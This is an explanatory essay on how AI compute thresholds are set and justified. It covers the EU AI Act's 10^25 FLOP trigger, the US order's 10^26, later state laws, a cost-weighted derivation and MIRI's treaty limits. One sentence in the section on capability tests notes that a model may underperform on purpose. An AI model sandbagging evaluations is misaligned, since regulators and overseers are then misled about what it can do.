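# How AI compute and capability thresholds are chosen and justified

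## What is a threshold for an AI model, and what happens when one is crossed?

A threshold for an AI model is a value of some measure at which a duty, a safeguard or a prohibition begins to apply. Legislators, companies and drafters of treaty proposals use thresholds to pick out the few models that may need special attention. The measure may be the amount of computation used to train the model, how well the model predicts text, or what the model can do, such as find and exploit flaws in software.

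Some thresholds are *triggers*, which create duties when crossed. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train is presumed to pose "systemic risk" unless its developer shows otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*).

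Other thresholds are *ceilings*, which developers may not cross, at least until they meet a condition. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on "common limits" and stay below them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone.

A model just above 10^25 operations is much like one just below it, but crossing the threshold changes what the developer must do next. Heim and Koessler want a compute threshold to serve only as an initial filter. Crossing it would lead to notification, testing and a few precautions, such as protection against theft. The tests would show whether the model had reached a *capability threshold*, a specified ability, such as giving a novice attacker substantial help, that calls for stronger safeguards. If the tests found no such ability, the developer could drop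 the precautions. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025) take the same view in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, treating the threshold as a reason to examine a model more closely.

### Training and computation

A large language model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed set of calculations that use them to predict what comes next in a text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama Team, describes two stages of building one. In *pre-training*, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. Each prediction leads to small adjustments of the parameters. In *post-training*, developers train the model further to follow instructions and to improve at particular tasks, such as coding and reasoning. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and its parameters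 are adjusted according to how each attempt scores.

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. *Training compute* is the total number of operations used to train a model, whereas FLOP/s means operations per second and measures the speed of a chip. Pistillo and colleagues compare training compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would then be the car's speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of the Nvidia A100, an AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so a developer would need about 53,000 A100s running at full speed to reach 10^25 operations in a week. *Inference compute*, a separate quantity, is the computation a finished model uses whenever it answers or acts.

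Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text it learned from can estimate its training compute:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

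Two of Meta's Llama models fall on either side of 10^25. One has 70 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, and the other has 405 billion and learned from about 15.6 trillion:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

The Llama Team gives the same total for the larger model. The smaller model's total is 63 per cent of the EU threshold, and the larger model's is nearly four times it.

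In a "mixture of experts" model, only some of the parameters process each token. The usual practice, which *UberWeb* (2026) follows in a comparison of published models, is to count only these active parameters in the formula. One model in that comparison, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore 1.3 × 10^24. Counting all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the EU's threshold.

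Developers can also estimate computation from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they actually achieve. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) permit any method, so long as the developer judges the estimate accurate to within 30 per cent. This margin doesn't affect the two Llama models, which are too far from the threshold, but it could matter for a model estimated at 8 × 10^24 operations, whose true total might be 10.4 × 10^24, above the threshold. The Commission allows the margin because precise figures can be hard to obtain, for example before training has finished, but it still expects developers to record their assumptions, method and uncertainty. People also disagree about which operations to count, because post-training and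 the production of artificial training text use computation too.

### From compute to risk

Legislators use training compute, which is easy to measure, as a *proxy* for risk, which is hard to measure. The proxy depends on a chain: more compute tends to go with lower loss, lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk.

A model's *pretraining loss*, also called log-perplexity, measures its error in predicting text it has not seen before. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the average of −ln p over the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. The loss would be about 0.69 if the model gave every correct token a probability of one half, and zero if it gave every correct token a probability of one.

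Researchers have observed that loss falls in a regular way as training compute grows, a pattern they call a *scaling law*. The law assumes that developers strike a sensible balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it is trained on. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) estimates the best balance. By one method, a model with 280 billion parameters should be trained on 7.1 trillion tokens, which takes 1.18 × 10^25 operations. By another, it should be trained on 20.1 trillion. A poor balance gives a higher loss for the same compute, but some developers depart from the best balance on purpose. The Llama Team trained its smaller models for much longer than is compute-optimal, because the resulting models perform better for the amount of compute needed to run them. Better algorithms also lower the loss that developers can reach with a given amount of compute.

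The relation between loss and capability is looser. Heim and Koessler point to tasks on which models got worse as they grew, though the trend later reversed on some of them. They also point to abilities that seem to appear suddenly while loss improves gradually. Some of this suddenness may come from how the tests are scored. If a test gives credit only for an exactly right answer to a math problem, a model that gets steadily closer scores zero until it gets the answer right.

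Post-training weakens the relation further. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a developer can make a model much better at science or programming without changing its pretraining loss. Total training compute can also mislead. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

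Finally, risk depends on more than capability. Heim and Koessler point to the number of people who want to misuse AI and their skill, the balance between attackers and defenders when both have AI, and how well institutions cope with attacks and failures. A model that is good at finding flaws in software is less dangerous if defenders have already used a similar model to repair them.

Each link in the chain is thus an imperfect correlation. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. Compute can support the claim that models with more of it are, as a group, more likely to be dangerous, but it can't show whether a particular model is dangerous.

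### What each measure can show, and when

Compute is the only one of the three measures that developers can state with much confidence before training begins. They choose the size of the model and the amount of text in advance, and they budget for the chips. Heim and Koessler estimate the rental cost of 10^25 operations at roughly $7 million in 2024, for the final training run alone, so developers have good reason to estimate compute accurately. A compute threshold can therefore trigger security measures before there is a model to steal. Developers can also forecast loss at this stage. The Llama Team, for instance, trained several small models to predict how a large one would perform on the same mixture of text. Forecasts of particular dangerous abilities are much less reliable, and forecasters disagree widely.

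Once training is over, developers can measure all three. Compute's one remaining advantage is that outsiders, such as data centre owners, can check it without seeing the model's design. Measuring loss takes one pass over unseen text, but the result depends on the text and on how the developer splits it into tokens. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) notes that OpenAI measured its models on text from its own codebase. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token. A limit based on loss could bind both companies equally only if they measured loss in the same way.

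Capability tests come closest to measuring what legislators want to know. Testers may give the model a standard exam, ask experts to probe it for dangerous behaviour, or measure *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. A model's failure on these tests is weak evidence that it lacks a capability, because a slightly different instruction can change the result, a developer can pick lenient tests, and a model may underperform on purpose. Progress in AI has also made testing harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at METR, an organisation that tests the most capable models, reports that the abilities that matter for automating AI research are becoming harder to measure.

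A model's pre-training compute and pre-training loss don't change after release, but its abilities may improve. Developers can add tools, improve the post-training or let the model use more inference compute on each answer. They can detect the resulting gains only by repeating capability tests, which Heim and Koessler recommend doing periodically for enhanced versions. The number of users, which affects how much harm a failure could do, also becomes known only after release.

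Some researchers would like to keep a single number but adjust it for improvements in algorithms. This number, *effective compute*, is the training compute a developer using older methods would have needed to reach the same performance. It cannot be calculated before training because the adjustment requires measuring performance. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now because researchers have not agreed which performance to measure or when.

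### Two kinds of error

Any threshold based on an imperfect proxy will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Heim and Koessler call a threshold overinclusive if it catches many harmless models and underinclusive if it misses many dangerous ones. Catching harmless models costs developers money and takes up regulators' time. If a dangerous model is missed, nobody outside the company may examine it before release.

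Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. A threshold of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would cover Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, while one of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would exclude even the 405-billion-parameter model. To reduce both errors, regulators need a measure that tracks risk more closely, or a second test after the first.

In 2024 Heim and Koessler placed the *frontier*, the most capable models existing at a given time, at between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. A threshold below that range would have provided a *safety margin*, a deliberate distance between the threshold and the level thought dangerous, but it would also have brought many more harmless models under regulation. A threshold above the range would have focused attention on models whose abilities nobody had yet seen. How much each error matters depends on the duty attached to the threshold, since an unnecessary ban does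 much more harm than an unnecessary notification. Heim and Koessler would therefore attach light duties to crude proxies and reserve burdensome or final ones for better measures.

### Choosing a measure and choosing a level

Heim and Koessler break the design of a threshold into five questions:

1. Which risks should the rule counter? (For example, large-scale harm to society.)
2. Which models could pose them? (Advanced general-purpose models.)
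3. Which metrics correspond to features of those models? (Training compute.)
4. At what level of the metric do the risks begin? (10^26 operations.)
5. Which requirements should apply above that level? (Reporting, testing and risk assessment.)

The questions affect one another. For example, a stricter requirement calls for a higher threshold, other things being equal. One can still answer the third question well and the fourth badly. The EU and the United States both chose training compute, but set levels that differed by a factor of ten. The US level was in a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in 2025.

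The arguments for compute as a measure are that it correlates with capability, that developers can estimate it early and that outsiders can check it. These arguments apply equally to a threshold of 10^25 and one of 10^26. A scaling law describes a gradual fall in loss, with no step at which danger starts, so the choice of a particular level has to be justified by evidence about the models near it or by a judgement about how harmful each kind of error would be.

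## Where did the legal limits of 10^25 and 10^26 operations come from?

President Biden signed an executive order containing the 10^26 limit on 30 October 2023, and European Union negotiators agreed on an AI Act containing the 10^25 limit on 8 December. The best-known frontier model at the time was OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI had not disclosed its training compute, but on 23 October the forecasting site Metaculus resolved a question about it, Tamay's *How many FLOPS will be used to train GPT-4* (2022), at 2.1 × 10^25 operations. By that estimate, the American limit was nearly five times GPT-4's training compute, and the European limit was slightly less than half of it.

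### The American order

Executive Order 14110, printed in the Federal Register (2023), set three thresholds for reporting to the federal government:

- 10^26 operations for AI models in general
- 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins
- 10^20 operations per second for computing clusters, counting only machines in a single data centre with fast links between them

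The developer of a model above either of the first two thresholds had to report its training plans, its protections against theft and the results of its safety tests. The owner of a large cluster had to report the cluster's location and computing power. Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained models that could help with cyberattacks. Until the department worked out a better definition, a model would count as able to help with cyberattacks if its training took more than 10^26 operations on a cluster above the 10^20 threshold.

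Section 4.2 of the order contains all these numbers but no reason for any of them. They applied only "until such technical conditions are defined" by the Secretary of Commerce, who was then supposed to update the conditions regularly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The number 10^26 had appeared before the order in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues on how governments might oversee the most advanced models. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, quotes its suggestion that "one simple approach" would be to treat any model above some amount of compute, "for example 10^26 FLOP", as potentially dangerous. The order's drafters may well have taken the number from this paper, but the order does not cite it. The paper offered 10^26 as an illustration and did not derive it from evidence about what models trained with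 that much compute could do.

A cluster at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second could train a reportable model, one that takes 10^26 operations, in about a month. At full theoretical speed, the training would take a million seconds, or about 12 days. Real training runs achieve perhaps 40 per cent of that speed, so it would take about 29 days. This would be a sensible reason for choosing the cluster threshold, but it is inferred from the arithmetic, and the drafters may have had another.

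The biological threshold is harder to explain. Heim and Koessler note that specialised biological tools, such as models that predict the shapes of proteins, need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models. The order set their threshold 1,000 times lower than the general one, making it ten times stricter relative to the compute they need. By July 2024, no developer had officially reported a general-purpose model above 10^26 operations, but researchers estimated that one biological model had already passed 10^23.

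Heim and Koessler doubt that any compute threshold suits these tools. Researchers have not established scaling laws for them as they have for language models, and data quality matters much more to what they can do. The tools are also cheap enough to train that a low threshold could cover many laboratories. Heim and Koessler are less sceptical about language models trained on biological data, though there is little evidence on how those scale either.

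### The European negotiations

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal had no compute threshold. According to Kutterer, the idea entered the legislative process late, and negotiators for the Commission, the Parliament and the member states discussed levels from 10^21 to 10^26 before choosing 10^25.

Outsiders had proposed alternatives. In *RCG Position Paper*, written in October 2023 for the policy organisation Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, Bas (2023) proposed a threshold of 10^24 operations. Seven existing models were above that level, and Bas argued that they might pose enough risk to deserve special attention, while a lower threshold would be harder to enforce and would cover models that mattered less. In a lobbying paper from the same month, Google (2023) rejected thresholds based on compute, training data or the number of users as unsuitable. It wanted binding rules only for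 general-purpose AI used in high-risk applications, and a code of practice for the developers of the most advanced models.

By 7 December the negotiators had a compromise text that would automatically classify any model above 10^25 operations as "systemic", according to press reports cited in Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023). The negotiators reached a political agreement the next day.

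On 11 December 2023, the Commission explained in *Artificial Intelligence – Questions and Answers* that the threshold captured the most advanced models of the day, "namely OpenAI's GPT-4 and likely Google DeepMind's Gemini". It said the capabilities of such models were "not yet well enough understood" and that they could pose systemic risks, so it was reasonable to give their developers extra obligations. The Commission called compute "a first proxy" for capability and expected to raise or lower the threshold as measurement improved.

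The Commission's explanation is the clearest official one for either number, though it was published only after the deal. The Commission argued that models above 10^25 were the most capable yet made and that nobody knew enough about them, not that models become dangerous at that level. This is a good reason to set the threshold low enough to include GPT-4, but Bas's 10^24 would also have included it. Unless the smaller models were already well understood, which the Commission didn't address, it is a weaker reason to choose 10^25 over 10^24.

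Its officials were also less definite in public. Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act rules* reports that, at a press conference on the deal, they said negotiators had chosen the criterion to include important generative models. They added that the rules had not been written with particular companies in mind, and that the companies were best placed to judge whether the rules covered their models.

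The legal scholar Philipp Hacker objected the day after the agreement that the threshold was too high. To his knowledge, it covered only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and perhaps one or two other models, though he considered the obligations themselves "fairly comprehensive and good" (Hacker, 2023). The Commission had much the same models in mind, but it saw the short list as evidence that the threshold worked.

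The Act gives its reasons for the threshold in Recital 111, part of the non-binding preamble. The recital describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and the number as an "initial threshold" that the Commission should adjust as algorithms and hardware improve. It also states that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk, but nobody had shown that 10^25 met that standard. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the Commission's research service had advised on the Act since 2020 but began studying the technical side of the chapter on general-purpose models only after the December agreement. That research can help the Commission apply or revise the threshold, but it can't have been the reason for the original choice.

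### What European law now provides

A general-purpose model falls into the Act's stricter category if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model that crosses 10^25 operations is presumed to have them. The Parliament and the Council amended the Act in July 2026, in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but did not change this threshold. The Commission can change it without a new Act, but Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to doing so.

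Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers usually know beforehand because they allocate computing power in advance (Recital 112).

With the notification, the developer may argue that "due to its specific characteristics" the model does not present systemic risks even though it meets the condition. The burden of proof lies with the developer, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which summarizes the Commission's guidelines. The Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold and anything else that bears on its capabilities. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model counts as having posed systemic risk from the moment it met the condition, so contesting gives the developer no grace period.

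A company cannot avoid the stricter category just by showing that it has mitigated its model's risks, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A company that spent 2 × 10^25 operations on a run that went badly, and ended up with a model well behind the leaders, would have a plausible case for avoiding it. A company with a leading model and excellent safeguards would not, because the stricter category exists to require those safeguards.

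Kutterer compares this procedure to the EU's Digital Markets Act, under which a large platform can argue that it should not count as a "gatekeeper" despite meeting the numerical criteria. Under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, a platform that disputes its classification has to go to court. Kutterer suggests that legislators included the right to rebut because so little was known about the risks specific to highly capable models.

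The Commission can also place a model below 10^25 in the stricter category, if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its results on capability tests, its autonomy and the tools it can use
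- its reach in the EU market, presumed to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end-users

The developer of a model designated in this way can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new and detailed reasons.

The compute threshold is thus the quickest of several ways for a model to qualify for the category, and the only one that a developer can check for its own model with a calculator. For this reason, Heim and Koessler expected it to matter most in the early years.

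### Above, at or below the frontier

Heim and Koessler estimated that the frontier in July 2024 lay between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. A regulator could have set a threshold above, within or below that range.

A threshold above the frontier covers only models that nobody has built yet, so it misses any existing models that are already dangerous. A threshold at the frontier also covers the best existing models. A regulator might choose this because those models show early signs of dangerous abilities, or to check the developers' assurances rather than rely on them. Heim and Koessler considered a threshold below the frontier "very cautious" for 2024, though they thought it could become reasonable if society adapted too slowly to what AI can do.

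The American order took the first approach, the AI Act took the second, and Bas's proposal of 10^24 would have taken the third. The AI Act's classification is based on its text, which defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The order's classification is inferred from the level of its threshold, but the inference is well supported, because no model was known to exceed 10^26 and the order asked companies about "ongoing or planned activities".

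This difference in placement accounts for most of the tenfold gap. Heim and Koessler's range can't prove this, because they drew it after both laws existed and used the same powers of ten as boundaries. GPT-4 is a better check because the estimate of its compute came before either number. Among powers of ten, 10^25 was the highest threshold that would include GPT-4, and 10^26 was the lowest that no existing model had reached. Legislators could therefore choose different numbers even if they agreed about how dangerous a given model was.

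The decision about existing models put the two limits on opposite sides of GPT-4, and rounding to powers of ten widened the gap between them to a factor of ten. GPT-4 was trained with 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so one government could have included it with a threshold of 2 × 10^25 while the other excluded it with a threshold of 3 × 10^25.

The AI Act's heavier duties start at 10^25 operations, while the American order required only reports, starting at 10^26. This is the reverse of what one might expect if the gap reflected the burden each law imposed. The rules for counting operations don't explain the gap either. The EU's count includes the computation used for fine-tuning and for producing artificial training data, which if anything makes its threshold slightly stricter than it looks.

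The largest training runs soon catch up with a threshold set above the frontier. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest runs take about 14 months to grow fivefold, which was the gap between GPT-4 and the American threshold.

### What the numbers cost

Neither government gave cost as its reason for choosing a level. But cost determines which companies can cross a threshold, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worked it out soon after the European deal. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, assumed that a developer rents Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour. Each chip can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second at low numerical precision, and Clark assumed that training achieves 40 per cent of that:

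2 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 2.9 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour

10^26 ÷ (2.9 × 10^18) ≈ 35 million chip-hours ≈ $69 million

He then multiplied by 1.5 to allow for bugs and failed runs, which gives about $104 million for 10^26 operations and $10.4 million for 10^25. On the same assumptions, reaching the order's biological threshold of 10^23 would cost about $100,000, which an ordinary university laboratory could afford.

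These estimates depend heavily on which chips are used. With the older A100, which many companies still used, Clark estimated that 10^26 operations would cost $119 million before allowing for failures. The European Commission has since estimated the cost of reaching 10^25 at "tens of millions of Euros", noticeably more than Clark's figure. Clark assumed bulk discounts and low-precision arithmetic, which both lower the cost.

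Clark predicted from the difference that the EU would end up regulating "far more companies/AI systems" than it had anticipated when it drafted the law. Very few companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, but many had spent more than $10 million, and he guessed that these included the French company Mistral. The Commission had named two models in December 2023. Bertuzzi reported that by April 2026, observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

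### Later laws that use 10^26

The American number outlived the order that introduced it. Legislators in California, New York and South Korea all used it, with different additional conditions.

| Law | Training compute | Additional condition | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | more than 10^26 | training cost above $100 million | vetoed September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | more than 10^26 | for the heavier duties, annual revenue above $500 million | in force since January 2026 |
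| RAISE Act, New York | more than 10^26 | annual revenue above $500 million | signed December 2025, with effect from 2027 |
| AI Basic Act decree, South Korea | at least 10^26 | advanced technology, with wide effects on life, safety or basic rights | in force since January 2026 |

SB 1047 used the same number as the order and the same unusual phrase, "integer or floating-point operations", so its drafters almost certainly took both from the order. Amendments meant to reassure smaller companies later added the condition that training cost more than $100 million. Clark estimated that 10^26 operations cost about $104 million in 2024, so the condition made almost no difference then. It would have mattered more as computing became cheaper. If prices had halved, a developer could have used nearly 2 × 10^26 operations before spending $100 million, and the bill would have stopped covering models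 trained with between 10^26 operations and that amount.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it selected models by size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous, and that a law aimed at the largest ones could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold. The bills differ mainly in the duties they impose. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down, whereas SB 53 mostly requires them to publish information and report serious incidents.

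SB 53 also replaced the model's cost with the company's revenue as a criterion. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when it releases the model, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, must also write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A start-up that raises enough money to train such a model is therefore exempt from the heavier duties until its revenue passes that level. This protects small businesses, but a company's revenue doesn't indicate how dangerous its model is.

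New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with a cost condition like the one in SB 1047. When Governor Hochul signed it, she and the legislators agreed on amendments that brought it close to SB 53 and adopted that law's revenue condition.

South Korea's AI Basic Act left the compute threshold to a government decree. Under the decree, the safety duties apply only to systems that reach 10^26 operations and also meet criteria on technology and impact. This test is narrower than the European one, under which a model that reaches the compute threshold is presumed to be covered unless the developer shows otherwise.

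Biden used the threshold of 10^26 operations before any model had reached it. Later legislators kept the same number, but by the time their laws took effect, developers were already selling models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

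## How could a compute threshold be derived from risk?

Legislators chose thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations largely by looking at which models existed in 2023. A regulator could instead estimate how likely a model trained with a given amount of compute is to be dangerous, weigh the harm of missing a dangerous model against the burden of regulating a harmless one, and set the threshold where the two balance.

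### Weighing false alarms against misses

Suppose a regulator must decide whether a duty should apply to a model without knowing whether the model is dangerous. Let p be the probability that it is. If the regulator applies the duty to a harmless model, it raises a false alarm, which costs C_FP (for "false positive"). If it leaves a dangerous model alone, it makes a miss, which costs C_FN (for "false negative"). Applying the duty therefore has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and not applying it has an expected cost of p × C_FN. The two are equal when

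p = C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

At any higher probability, applying the duty is the cheaper choice.

This rule is standard in decision theory and is not specific to AI. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies it to donated kidneys, which can go to patients in the normal sequence of offers or outside it. If wrongly keeping a kidney in the sequence carries a loss of 1 and wrongly taking it out carries a loss of 0.5, the kidney should stay in the sequence only when the probability that it belongs there is at least 1 ÷ 1.5, or two thirds.

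To turn the rule into a compute threshold, the regulator also needs to know how p rises with compute. Nobody knows this, so the numbers that follow are illustrative and are not estimates. Suppose that a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm. The threshold then belongs where p is 1 ÷ (1 + 99), or 1 per cent. Suppose also that p follows an S-shaped logistic curve:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(x − m)/s))

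Here x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, m is the midpoint, where p is 50 per cent, and s is the scale, which is larger when the curve rises more gradually. With m = 27 and s = 0.5, the probability of danger is about 0.2 per cent at 10^24 operations, 2 per cent at 10^25, 12 per cent at 10^26 and 50 per cent at 10^27. It reaches 1 per cent at

x = 27 − 0.5 × ln 99 ≈ 24.7

which is about 5 × 10^24 operations, or half the EU's threshold. Other inputs give very different answers:

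| Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm | Midpoint | Scale | Threshold (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 10^27 | 0.5 | 5.0 × 10^24 |
| 9 | 10^27 | 0.5 | 8.0 × 10^25 |
| 999 | 10^27 | 0.5 | 3.5 × 10^23 |
| 99 | 10^26 | 0.5 | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| 99 | 10^28 | 0.5 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| 99 | 10^27 | 0.25 | 7.1 × 10^25 |
| 99 | 10^27 | 1 | 2.5 × 10^22 |

Each row below the first changes only one input, yet the highest threshold is more than 3,000 times the lowest. The scale makes the most difference. Doubling it from 0.5 to 1 lowers the threshold about 200-fold, because even small models have some chance of being dangerous on a more gradual curve. A regulator who is very unsure where danger begins should use a large scale, so uncertainty is a reason for a lower threshold if a miss does much more harm than a false alarm.

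The same calculation can start from a threshold and find how much worse a miss would have to be than a false alarm to justify it. On the original curve, a threshold of 10^26 would be right if a miss were about 7 times as bad as a false alarm, 10^25 if it were about 55 times as bad, and 10^24 if it were about 400 times as bad.

A false alarm costs less when the duty is light, so the rule supports a lower threshold for registration than for a ban. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that registration has almost no downside compared with the risks at stake. The cost of a miss, C_FN, should include only the harm the duty would have prevented. If the threshold triggers tests that prevent only half the harm, C_FN is half as large and the threshold in the example rises to 1.1 × 10^25.

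Regulators may also want a safety margin. Heim and Koessler suggest a buffer of about a factor of ten, in case developers find better ways to enhance models after pre-training. In the example, this would lower the threshold to 5 × 10^23. The buffer makes sense if the curve describes models as developers can enhance them now, but it counts later improvements twice if the curve already allows for them.

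The main difficulty is that nobody can measure the curve. The kidney researchers could check their rule against a set of test organs. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that frontier AI has no historical data, that failures may take new forms, and that interactions between technology and society are hard to model. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which polled 166 experts in late 2024, also states that it remains unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them.

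The same rule is easier to apply after training, when testers can gather evidence about a particular model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If an unsafe model would cause harm in 1 case in 100, the regulator needs at least 915 tests without a failure before allowing release. If it would cause harm in 1 case in 10,000, the regulator needs 92,097, which is out of reach of existing practice, according to the paper. A regulator who sets a compute threshold before training has no test results for the new model, so they must estimate the probability from older models and judgement.

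### MIRI's limits of 10^24 and 10^22

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence until someone can build it safely. Its technical governance team has drafted a treaty to do this and has explained its choice of thresholds in unusual detail, though it doesn't quantify the probability of danger.

The draft, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, imagines a coalition of countries led by the United States and China. Its members would

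- prohibit any training run above 10^24 operations
- prohibit post-training above 10^23 operations, including further training of models that existed before the agreement
- approve and monitor any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations

Developers could train smaller models without permission, and people could keep using existing models of any size. For a monitored run, the developer would submit its code and data in advance and use only approved techniques. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site would both have to agree in writing before training began, and the coalition's technical body could halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities. The body could also make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

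MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives the reasons for these numbers. MIRI would rather limit capabilities directly, but a dangerous model may be impossible to contain by the time anyone can test it, so MIRI limits compute instead. The thresholds are meant to allow people the most advanced AI possible without substantially increasing catastrophic risk.

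Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could do AI research by itself. Scaling laws can't be used to estimate the amount, because they predict loss rather than abilities and assume that algorithms and data stay the same, when both are improving quickly. MIRI describes its ceiling as a gamble that 10^24 operations would not be enough for superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the treaty begins. The lower threshold of 10^22 operations involves another gamble, that secret research after that date would not make this smaller amount enough for superintelligence.

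MIRI also thinks that existing models may be close to some dangerous abilities. Companies had begun to say they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and anecdotal evidence suggested that AI was speeding up the companies' own AI development. MIRI is especially worried about automated research, because a ban on certain kinds of research would be harder to verify if many people had AI that could do it.

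MIRI concludes from this uncertainty that governments should be cautious. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. MIRI believes that a miss would be extraordinarily harmful and that the curve is very gradual, and under the decision rule both beliefs lower the threshold. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable.

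This is a strong argument for a low threshold if one shares MIRI's view of the danger, but it doesn't lead specifically to 10^24. If missing a dangerous training run means extinction, the rule can justify 10^23 or 10^20 just as easily. MIRI's reasons for not going lower are mostly practical. It doesn't want to give up the value of safe AI, and it set the monitoring threshold high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. Higher thresholds are also easier to monitor, since a run on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one on 1,000, but MIRI chose not to weigh this heavily.

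Part of the margin is meant to cover progress in algorithms. MIRI expected a treaty to take effect one to two years later, and it cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold a year. After two years at that rate, a model trained with 10^24 operations would match one that had needed 9 × 10^24. MIRI suspects the true rate is faster. It estimates that two near-frontier models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations to train, so the treaty would have made training either one illegal.

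Scher and colleagues defend a limit below existing levels by pointing to arms control. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than 4,000 warheads each. These precedents suggest that rival countries can agree to reduce what they already have. They are less useful for choosing a compute limit, because negotiators knew what a battleship or a warhead could do, and it is harder to know what an AI system trained with a given amount of compute could do.

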